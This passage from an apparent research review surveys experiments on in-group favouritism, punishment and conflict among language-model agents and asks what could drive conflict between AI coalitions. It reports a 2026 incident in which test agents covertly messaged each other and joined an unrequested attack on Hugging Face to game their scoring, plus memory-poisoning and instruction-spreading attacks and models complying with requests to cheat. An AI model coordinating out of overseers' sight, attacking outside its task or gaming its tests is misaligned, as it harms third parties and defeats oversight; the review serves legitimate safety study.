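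The history effect has the same problem, because the main measure mixes generosity with bias. Chen reports that history makes agents more generous. Most models' agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points when they had no log, but at most 2.8 when they had one. Suppose an agent without a log gives the insider 3 points and the outsider 1, and an agent with a log gives them 7.5 and 2.5. The insider's share is 75% both times, but measured favouritism rises from 2 points to 5. On several of the stronger models, though, agents with a log gave outsiders nothing, which is extreme favouritism on any measure.

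The label may also matter more than its direct effect suggests, because a small label effect could grow into a large bias as agents copy one another. The agents in a society were copies of one model and were assigned to groups at random, so the first act of favouritism can only have been a response to the labels. The other agents then saw it in their logs and could copy it.

### Agents that copy their group

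To find out what agents learn from the log, Chen replaced it with invented ones. In the first, each group had favoured its own members for ten rounds. In the second, everyone had divided the points evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group had favoured the other group. In the fourth, both groups had favoured themselves, but of the two people the agent now had to judge, the insider had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version for some of the models, with the group names hidden. A negative number means the outsider got more.

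| | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone divided evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-4.1-mini** | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| **gpt-5.6-terra** | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

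When everyone had divided evenly, agents' favouritism toward their own group was between 0 and 1.6 points on all eighteen models. When their own group had favoured the other side, agents on every model favoured the other side too. This reversal is hard to explain if the models were only repeating what psychology textbooks say about groups, because people in such experiments favour their own group.

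When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models relied on the individual's record, while the four smallest relied on the group's.

The last three models in the table had divided points almost perfectly evenly in live play. Astra, OpenAI's flagship, did so in 590 of 592 replies. Chen attributes this to every agent starting with an even split, seeing that its group was even-handed, and carrying on in the same way. When Chen gave Astra a log of groups that favoured themselves, it favoured insiders by 5.61 points. It was responding almost entirely to what others had done, since a log of only its own past favouritism produced a bias of just 0.23 points. Sonnet 5.5 also followed the log of biased groups, but gave some weight to its own past choices.

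Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but barely copied favouritism towards insiders. A group of Opus agents therefore looks harder to turn partisan by example than a group of Astra or Sonnet agents, although all three look equally impartial when they have no example to follow.

Chen calls this behaviour conformity, but some of it may be repayment. When the log shows groups favouring their own members, the agent has received more from insiders, so an agent that returns favours will give them more. In another of Chen's experiments, agents who declined to change groups often explained that members had consistently returned their support. Repayment can't explain all of the bias, because it extended to newcomers who had never given anyone anything. On gpt-4.1-mini, history raised favouritism by 3.49 points between two labelled strangers, nearly as much as between two familiar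 agents. Many models also showed strong favouritism when they saw only their own past choices, so some agents may have been repeating those choices.

### Cheats, persecutors and deserters

Agents in Chen's societies could not take points from one another, so they could punish only by giving less. In the costly version, an agent can keep what it withholds, whereas people in the Swiss and Papua New Guinean experiments had to pay to punish.

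In one scripted history, an insider who has never dealt with the agent is caught cheating in a tournament. Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models then gave the cheat nothing but treated the rest of the group much as before. On several models, mostly the older or smaller ones, an insider who cheated received between 1 and 4.3 points more than an outsider who cheated. Chen takes this as leniency towards insiders and finds no black sheep effect. But an agent that gives every cheat nothing can't give a cheating insider less than a cheating outsider, so the test had little chance of finding that effect on the harshest models.

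Public disavowal was a better sign of severity towards insiders. Agents could pay 1 point to disavow the cheat, and on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% did. This gained them no points and took none from the cheat, so it looks more like protecting the group's name, one explanation psychologists give for the black sheep effect in people. The agents also readily followed the group. When the other members excused the cheat, the share who paid fell to 44% on gpt-4.1 and 8% on o3. The Claude models differed widely here, with 100% of Haiku 4.5 agents paying, 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and none of the Opus 5.5 agents.

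In another history, two insiders persecute the agent for five rounds while the rest of the group goes along with it. On most models, agents stopped giving to insiders who had taken no direct part, and kept 8 or 9 of their ten points instead of giving them to the other group. Their favouritism recovered most when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the persecutors. Fifteen rounds later, gpt-5.6-terra agents favoured insiders by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after the persecutors had returned the stolen points, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nobody had done anything.

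Persecution by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points with gpt-4o and fell by 2.0 with gpt-5.1. So attacks from outside didn't reliably unite these agents, whereas the defenders in De Dreu's contests felt closer to their teammates the more the attackers spent.

Chen also let agents change groups for free, and found no model whose agents punished members who had left. Turkana warriors, by contrast, punish deserters, who endanger the other warriors. An agent that leaves its group in this experiment does very little harm to the remaining members.

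### How far Chen's results can be trusted

Chen is the sole author, and the paper is very recent. Each comparison uses only four to eight societies. The small sample is less of a problem than it would be with people, because copies of one model behave alike, but for the same reason, running more societies would not add much variety.

Prompt wording is a bigger worry. When Chen rewrote the prompts in plain prose, the history effect on gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 to −0.10, so one of the clearest examples in the paper depends on the wording. Chen makes the strong claim about history only for nine stronger models, on which the effect exceeded 2 points under all four wordings. By contrast, the label effect in the costly version stayed small on every model and wording.

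The costs are also nominal, because an agent that keeps 4 points can't spend them. The costly version therefore shows how a model responds to the idea of a cost.

Chen's experiment does not measure spite. The worst an agent can do to an outsider is give nothing, and someone loyal to insiders might do that without wishing outsiders harm. A test for spite would have to let agents give up some of their own points to destroy an innocent outsider's points.

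### When the other group is human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, asked what happens when the division between groups is also the division between AI agents and people. They split 64 agents into two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to allocate points between two others, where more for one always meant less for the other. Sometimes both recipients belonged to the agent's own group or both belonged to the other group, which showed how agents allocated points when group membership could make no difference.

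When both groups consisted of agents, the choices shifted towards the insider under three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. The shift disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human, and came back when the agents were unsure whether the others were human. They conclude that the models have learned to treat people fairly, but that this fairness depends on the agents believing the others are human, and that this belief is easy to disturb. They also show that an attacker can bring the bias back by planting a false belief in an agent's profile or memory.

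The agents gained and lost nothing, so Chen's criticism of the costless task applies here too. The bias might be much smaller if agents had to give up some of their own payoff to favour an insider. Chen's results also suggest that the bias varies between models, because Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed no label effect even in the costless version. Wang and colleagues describe the bias as intrinsic to agents, which goes too far if some current models don't have it. The comparison between human and artificial outsiders is more informative, because the payoffs stayed the same and only the description of the other group changed.

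### Agents who believe they are in danger

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, gave agents much more freedom to do harm. Twenty-five agents with different personalities lived in a virtual town for three simulated days, where they went to work, met in cafés and talked. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, A and B, and kept inserting beliefs into their perceptions and memories, so that some agents strongly felt that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, some both and some neither. Another language model then read the record of the agents' actions and counted those hostile to the other group.

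Both kinds of threat increased hostility. The threat to safety and resources had about twice the effect of the threat to values, which added almost nothing when agents already faced a physical threat. Agents were less hostile in the hour after friendly contact with the other group. The researchers did not prompt this contact, so the link is only a correlation, and agents who were already less hostile may have sought more contact. When the groups lived in separate parts of town, there was less hostility overall, and most of it came from the larger group.

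Threat also mattered in Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk's experiment with people, in which aggression fell substantially once the other group posed no threat. But Abdurahman and colleagues repeatedly told each agent how it felt, so the agents had not discovered a danger or inferred one from the other group's behaviour. A language model playing a frightened character may write hostile scenes because such stories usually contain them.

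The choice of model matters even more. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because it has relatively few built-in restraints. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either suppressed hostility completely or refused to produce it. The simulation therefore gives some evidence about which beliefs make a permissive model more hostile, but hardly any about how often agents built on other models would attack. Abdurahman and colleagues intend the simulation mainly as a way to study human conflict.

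### Models as punishers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults in the observer's role of a third-party punishment game without groups. One player divided 30 points between themselves and another player. The observer, who held 10 points, could accept the division or pay between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 35 times for GPT-3.5. If a person punished half the time, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing about 92% of the time. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models mostly left a 15:15 split alone but punished a 16:14 split about as often as a 20:10 split. Their decisions generally depended less on the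 cost of punishing than people's did, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more. Asking agents to rate their feelings before deciding made them punish more, as it did with people.

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same game with five models and 54 people, and reports that the agents respond to both the degree of unfairness and the cost of punishing. The two findings are compatible, because a model can respond to the cost and still respond less than people do. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, appear in both experiments.

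Neither game tests parochial punishment, because the players aren't sorted into groups. The threshold would also make such a test difficult, because an agent that punishes almost every unequal division can't punish outsiders much more often than insiders. It also couldn't punish them more severely, since punishment wipes out all the divider's earnings. An experiment would need to let agents choose the size of the fine, as the Swiss observers could. All these models are older than the newest ones in Chen's experiment, and newer models may behave differently.

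Agents that pay to punish others don't always punish the wrongdoers. In Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. The agents used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model. At three of these sizes, members who had contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest version clearly targeted low contributors, as people mostly do.

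People who punish high contributors may be taking revenge on those who punished them, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Contributions in the last round were up to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without, whereas in an earlier experiment with people they were about 12 tokens higher. Teo warns that the targeting is unstable and changes with the wording. The targeting looks more like confusion about the game than hostility to generous members.

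If agents in a team contest punished in this way, they would fine the highest spenders, which might push spending down. In Nottingham, by contrast, students who spent a lot fined those who spent little, and this drove up the cost of the conflict. Larger models might well behave more like the students, however, since the largest Qwen model punished the low contributors.

### Teams of models in competition

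Rivalry between teams also affects how models treat their teammates. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran six-agent prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In the first version, each agent played every other agent for a personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only against the other team. In the third, the teams competed and agents also played against their own teammates. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

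| | No teams | Rival team only | Rival team and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi4** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 agents cooperated most in the third version, and mainly with their teammates. Tonini and Galke compare this with a theory that people cooperate more when repeated interactions and competition between groups are combined than with either alone. Cogito behaved differently and scored worst on questions about how the game worked.

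A simpler explanation for the Qwen3 and Phi4 results is that Tonini and Galke instructed the agents in the third version to aim for the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. Two teammates who both cooperate earn 6 points for the team, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that follows the instruction should therefore cooperate with teammates, whether or not rivalry affects it. The experiment shows that some models can work out which behaviour serves a team goal, but not that competition makes them loyal. A version with the same instruction and no rival team would help to separate the effect of the instruction from that of competition.

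Unlike the Nottingham teams, these agents could not spend resources on a fight. In May 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed comparisons between models and people and found none for lottery contests or for all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays and only the highest wins. No such comparison seems to have appeared since.

Teo expects models to choose roughly the textbook solution in familiar games, because those solutions are in their training data, while people deviate from them in systematic ways. If so, a team of models under the Nottingham rules would buy about 250 tokens, compared with the 1,035 that student teams bought. But Teo's own public goods experiment casts doubt on this. The textbook solution there is to contribute nothing, yet without punishment the Qwen agents contributed between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens in the last round. Agents this generous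 to their group might also overspend in a contest, as people do.

The nearest thing to a contest between people and models is a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed the models. In the usual form of the game, troops held back are worth nothing, so it can't show whether models would use too many resources to win.

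## Which human causes could arise in coalitions of AI agents

Nobody seems to have run a contest in which teams of AI agents could waste resources fighting each other, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents joined an attack that no person had requested. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

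Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were still trying to get a passing score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the shared project and because they tended to help their "peers". Hugging Face was not a rival, and these motives are closer to loyalty than to hostility between groups.

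METR's evidence on motive comes from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. This is better evidence than people's explanations afterwards, which the Swiss experimenters asked for, though written reasoning can leave things out. The three investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

### Copying the group

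Agents can come to favour insiders by copying other members, if there is some bias to copy and they can see what the others do. A shared log or message board is enough for that. The bias may have to come from outside, because the newest models in Chen's experiment divided points evenly until Chen showed them a partisan history.

An attacker could introduce one of these causes into a coalition of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes work by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to a million agents, in which a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through the agents' ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, about 20 steps would reach a million.

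In the Hugging Face incident, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90% after one agent demonstrated a working way in. This looks like the contagion among the Slovak pupils. But agents built on the same models, with the same aim and the same news, may have reached the same conclusion independently.

### Hostility learned from people or from winning

Agents could learn from human writing to want to harm outsiders. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which language models showed strong hostility to the other side in American politics, much as people do. Hammond and colleagues write that models may also pick up vengefulness and the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

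The model in the virtual town was capable of hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished its hostile replies from its peaceful ones. When they added that pattern while the model responded to new encounters, the average hostility of its replies rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

Training could also produce hostility. Hammond and colleagues argue that people may have evolved to be spiteful towards outsiders because spite helped them compete, and that AI systems could become spiteful in the same way if developers select those that outperform others.

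The advantage of spite depends on the number of rivals. Suppose a developer keeps whichever agent finishes furthest above the average of the others. With two agents, taking a point from the rival is worth as much as earning one. By the formula for the Nottingham contest, each would spend 500 points instead of 250 in a one-on-one fight. With eleven agents, taking a point from one rival lowers the average of the other ten by only 0.1, and each would spend 275. Training against a single opponent therefore rewards spite far more than training in a large population. Even then, an agent may learn to win one game without wanting to harm anyone in the next. Hammond and colleagues support their argument mostly with theory, not with an experiment in which competitive training made a language model spiteful.

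Competitive instructions can change how models behave without any training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, a 2025 experiment on zero-sum debates, competitive pressure led models to behave harmfully and neglect the task. Judges who focused on the task reduced this behavior, while biased incentives made it worse. Behavior also differed between models in *neuralFOMO* (2025), which compared eight of them in a game of allocating points. Llama-4-Maverick used destructive strategies, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B consistently cooperated. Neither experiment tested hostility between groups.

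AI agents might inherit human hostility between groups, because models have learned what it looks like and a threat or a competitive prompt can bring it out. But people are less hostile in experiments than their political arguments suggest. In the laboratory, only about 6% of choices harmed the other group when players could help their own side without doing harm, so a model that copied people faithfully would usually leave outsiders alone. Developers also train models to avoid hostility, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed it in tests for the virtual town. A model gives up nothing when it writes hostile words about a political party, whereas the Swiss supporters gave up money. On this evidence, a set-up can bring out hostility in current models, but there is little sign that agents bring it to every encounter.

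### Pressure on members who hold back

A coalition has reason to punish shirkers only if some members want to shirk, and agents that share one goal do not. The agents in the Hugging Face incident only partly shared a goal. Each had its own task to pass, and some of the group's experiments would ruin the chances of passing for whichever agent volunteered for them.

METR describes agents that tried to recruit others with little budget left, which had the least to lose. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent's task was lost anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have given in. A different agent abandoned a risky experiment because the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its own task.

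The pressure in these cases came from arguments, not fines, so the incident is a weak parallel to Nottingham. Some models will pay to punish, but Teo's smaller Qwen agents often fined the wrong members. Hammond and colleagues point out that cooperation often depends on willingness to punish, and that vengefulness is a cruder way to achieve it than carefully measured penalties. But better penalties would not necessarily make conflicts between coalitions milder. The Nottingham students aimed their fines quite accurately at low spenders, which drove up spending on the conflict.

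### Striking first without feeling fear

An agent can attack pre-emptively without feeling fear. With the costs in the earlier example of a race to strike first, an agent that minimizes its expected costs would strike whenever it puts the risk of being attacked above one in ten. It could get that estimate from its instructions, from false information in its memory or from watching the other side prepare.

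Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested, which are now old, escalated conflicts, and arms races developed even from a neutral start with peaceful options available. Mutual fear would produce arms races, but a model playing a government may also be imitating accounts of governments in its training data. In the virtual town, strengthening the model's internal pattern for threat made its replies only slightly more hostile, far less so than strengthening its pattern for hostility.

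Hammond and colleagues also suggest that reliable AI systems could avoid some of the misjudgements that escalate human conflicts, because they can weigh more information and estimate probabilities better. This would prevent strikes based on exaggerated fears, but it would not help when the danger is real, because an agent that correctly estimates the risk at 15% would still strike in the example above.

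### Handing the decision to a machine

People do more harm when nobody can tell whose choice counted, and delegating to a machine may obscure responsibility in a similar way. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants earned more for reporting higher numbers from ten private die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them.

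| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| **The participant** | 95% |
| **A machine following rules the participant chose for each number** | about 75% |
| **A machine trained on examples the participant picked** | about 50% |
| **A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit"** | about 15% |

The 597 participants cheated most when they could ask for profit without explicitly asking for a lie. Results were similar in a second experiment in which people could choose whether to delegate.

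Delegating in ordinary language had a smaller effect. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not reliably request more cheating from machines than from human agents. But when Köbis and colleagues gave the requests for full cheating to four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents refused much more often, even though complying earned them money. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions was the most effective remedy, but it usually did not eliminate the cheating.

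The result on lying about a die may not carry over to attacking another group, and newer models may refuse more. If it does carry over, a coalition of AI agents would have no member who refuses. Discussion and majority voting stopped most of the Slovak students who wanted to destroy money. But copies of one model are likely to give the same answer, so a vote among three of them may be little safer than asking one.

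Dividing up the work can also spread responsibility. In the Hugging Face incident, nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. But the agents knew the attack was wrong, so ignorance of the overall plan doesn't explain why they joined.

### Incentives without hostility

Agents could also fight destructively without any of these causes. Free-riding would not limit spending by agents that share one goal, so under the Nottingham rules each side would spend 1,000 tokens instead of 250.

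The gap grows with the size of the coalition. The table uses the Nottingham rule that every member of the winning side receives 1,000 points.

| Members per side | Self-interested: tokens per side | Shared goal: tokens per side | Self-interested: share of prize wasted | Shared goal: share of prize wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 250 | 1,000 | 12.5% | 50% |
| **20** | 250 | 5,000 | 2.5% | 50% |
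| **100** | 250 | 25,000 | 0.5% | 50% |

When group members share a goal, half the prize is lost in the fight regardless of group size, whereas free-riding among self-interested members makes the fight almost negligible in a large group.

Real people free-ride less than this, and the student teams spent about as much over 20 rounds as four agents with a shared goal would. But the students spent less as they gained experience. Experience would give the agents no reason to do the same, because their own calculation recommends spending 1,000.

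Whoever deploys the agents also has an incentive to give them a shared goal. If only one side's agents share a goal, that side buys 640 tokens in equilibrium, the other side buys 160, and the side with the shared goal wins 80% of the time. The next table shows a four-member team's average gain after paying for its tokens.

| | Rivals self-interested | Rivals share a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Own members self-interested** | 1,750 | 640 |
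| **Own members share a goal** | 2,560 | 1,000 |

The two deployers are therefore in the same prisoner's dilemma as student teams that can talk only among themselves.

This calculation assumes that the agents take into account the points they spend on tokens. If their instructions are only to win, and leftover points are worth nothing to them, each side should spend all 4,000 of its points, so together they would spend 8,000 points fighting over a prize worth 4,000. A badly chosen goal could therefore do more damage than the spite or loyalty of the Nottingham students. Agents can also misread their incentives. In the Hugging Face incident, they thought a scorer would examine how they had reached their answers, and spent days trying to get round it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check.

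Agents with separate goals free-ride. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for shared-resource games, under instructions to be either selfish or collective. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of higher earners. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish agents, and everyone did badly.

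In one of the games, members contribute points to a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. For each point contributed, a member of a group of 4 gets back 0.5 points, but a member of a group of 64 gets back only about 0.03. This difference does not depend on hostility, and the agents could not identify one another.

Free-riding ruins a common fund, but it would also restrain a coalition in a fight, because members would leave the fighting to others. Giving the agents on one side a shared goal solves the free-riding problem in the fund but makes fights between groups worse, unless the goal also includes the other side's interests.

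### What could make AI coalitions more peaceful

Both sides might use copies of the same model. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy should expect it to make the same choice, and so should cooperate. In the contest, two teams that always buy the same number of tokens each win half the time, so almost everything they spend is wasted.

Suppose each team puts the chance that its rival will match whatever it buys at *q*, and otherwise takes the rival's spending as given. The shared-goal equilibrium then falls to

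1,000 × (1 − *q*)

Each side buys 500 tokens when *q* is 0.5, but only 100 when *q* is 0.9. The argument is controversial, because neither team's choice causes the other's. Two copies with different instructions may also choose differently. Similarity can also be dangerous, since two copies may misjudge a threat in the same way, or cooperate with each other against a third party.

Agents might also be better than people at making promises they can't break. Binding payments kept most of Kimbrough and Sheremeta's pairs from fighting, but non-binding ones seldom did. The strategies in Willis and colleagues' experiment were programs that people could read before using them. A rival that could inspect such a program and be sure the other side was running it would know whether the program would keep a truce. Hammond and colleagues caution that much of the work on such commitments is still theoretical,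 and that agents could also make binding threats.

In the Hugging Face incident, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose. Signatures can support trust by proving who sent a message, but they can't guarantee that the sender will keep a promise. One agent also appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

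Bargaining should be easier for agents as well, since they can consider many possible deals and monitor whether both sides keep them. But there may be several reasonable ways to divide a prize, and two sides that insist on different ones can still fight. Non-binding communication within a coalition could also help it fight, as it did for groups in Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's contest.

### The missing experiment

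To separate these causes, researchers would need to let teams of current models spend points to destroy one another's resources. Unspent points would need a use, such as getting more time on a later task, because otherwise spending them would not be much of a sacrifice. The teams should also be able to help the other side or leave it alone.

The most important control is a single agent with the same total budget, goal and opponent as a team. If it destroys as much as the team does, belonging to a group is not the cause. Giving half the teams a shared score and scoring members of the other teams separately would show how much restraint comes from free-riding.

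Varying the price of destruction and whether the other side can strike back would help to separate spite, fear and a wish to get ahead, as it does with people. If agents spend on conflict only when there is a prize, that would suggest they are responding to ordinary incentives. The experiment would need many different models, because a thousand runs of one model mostly show what that model does.
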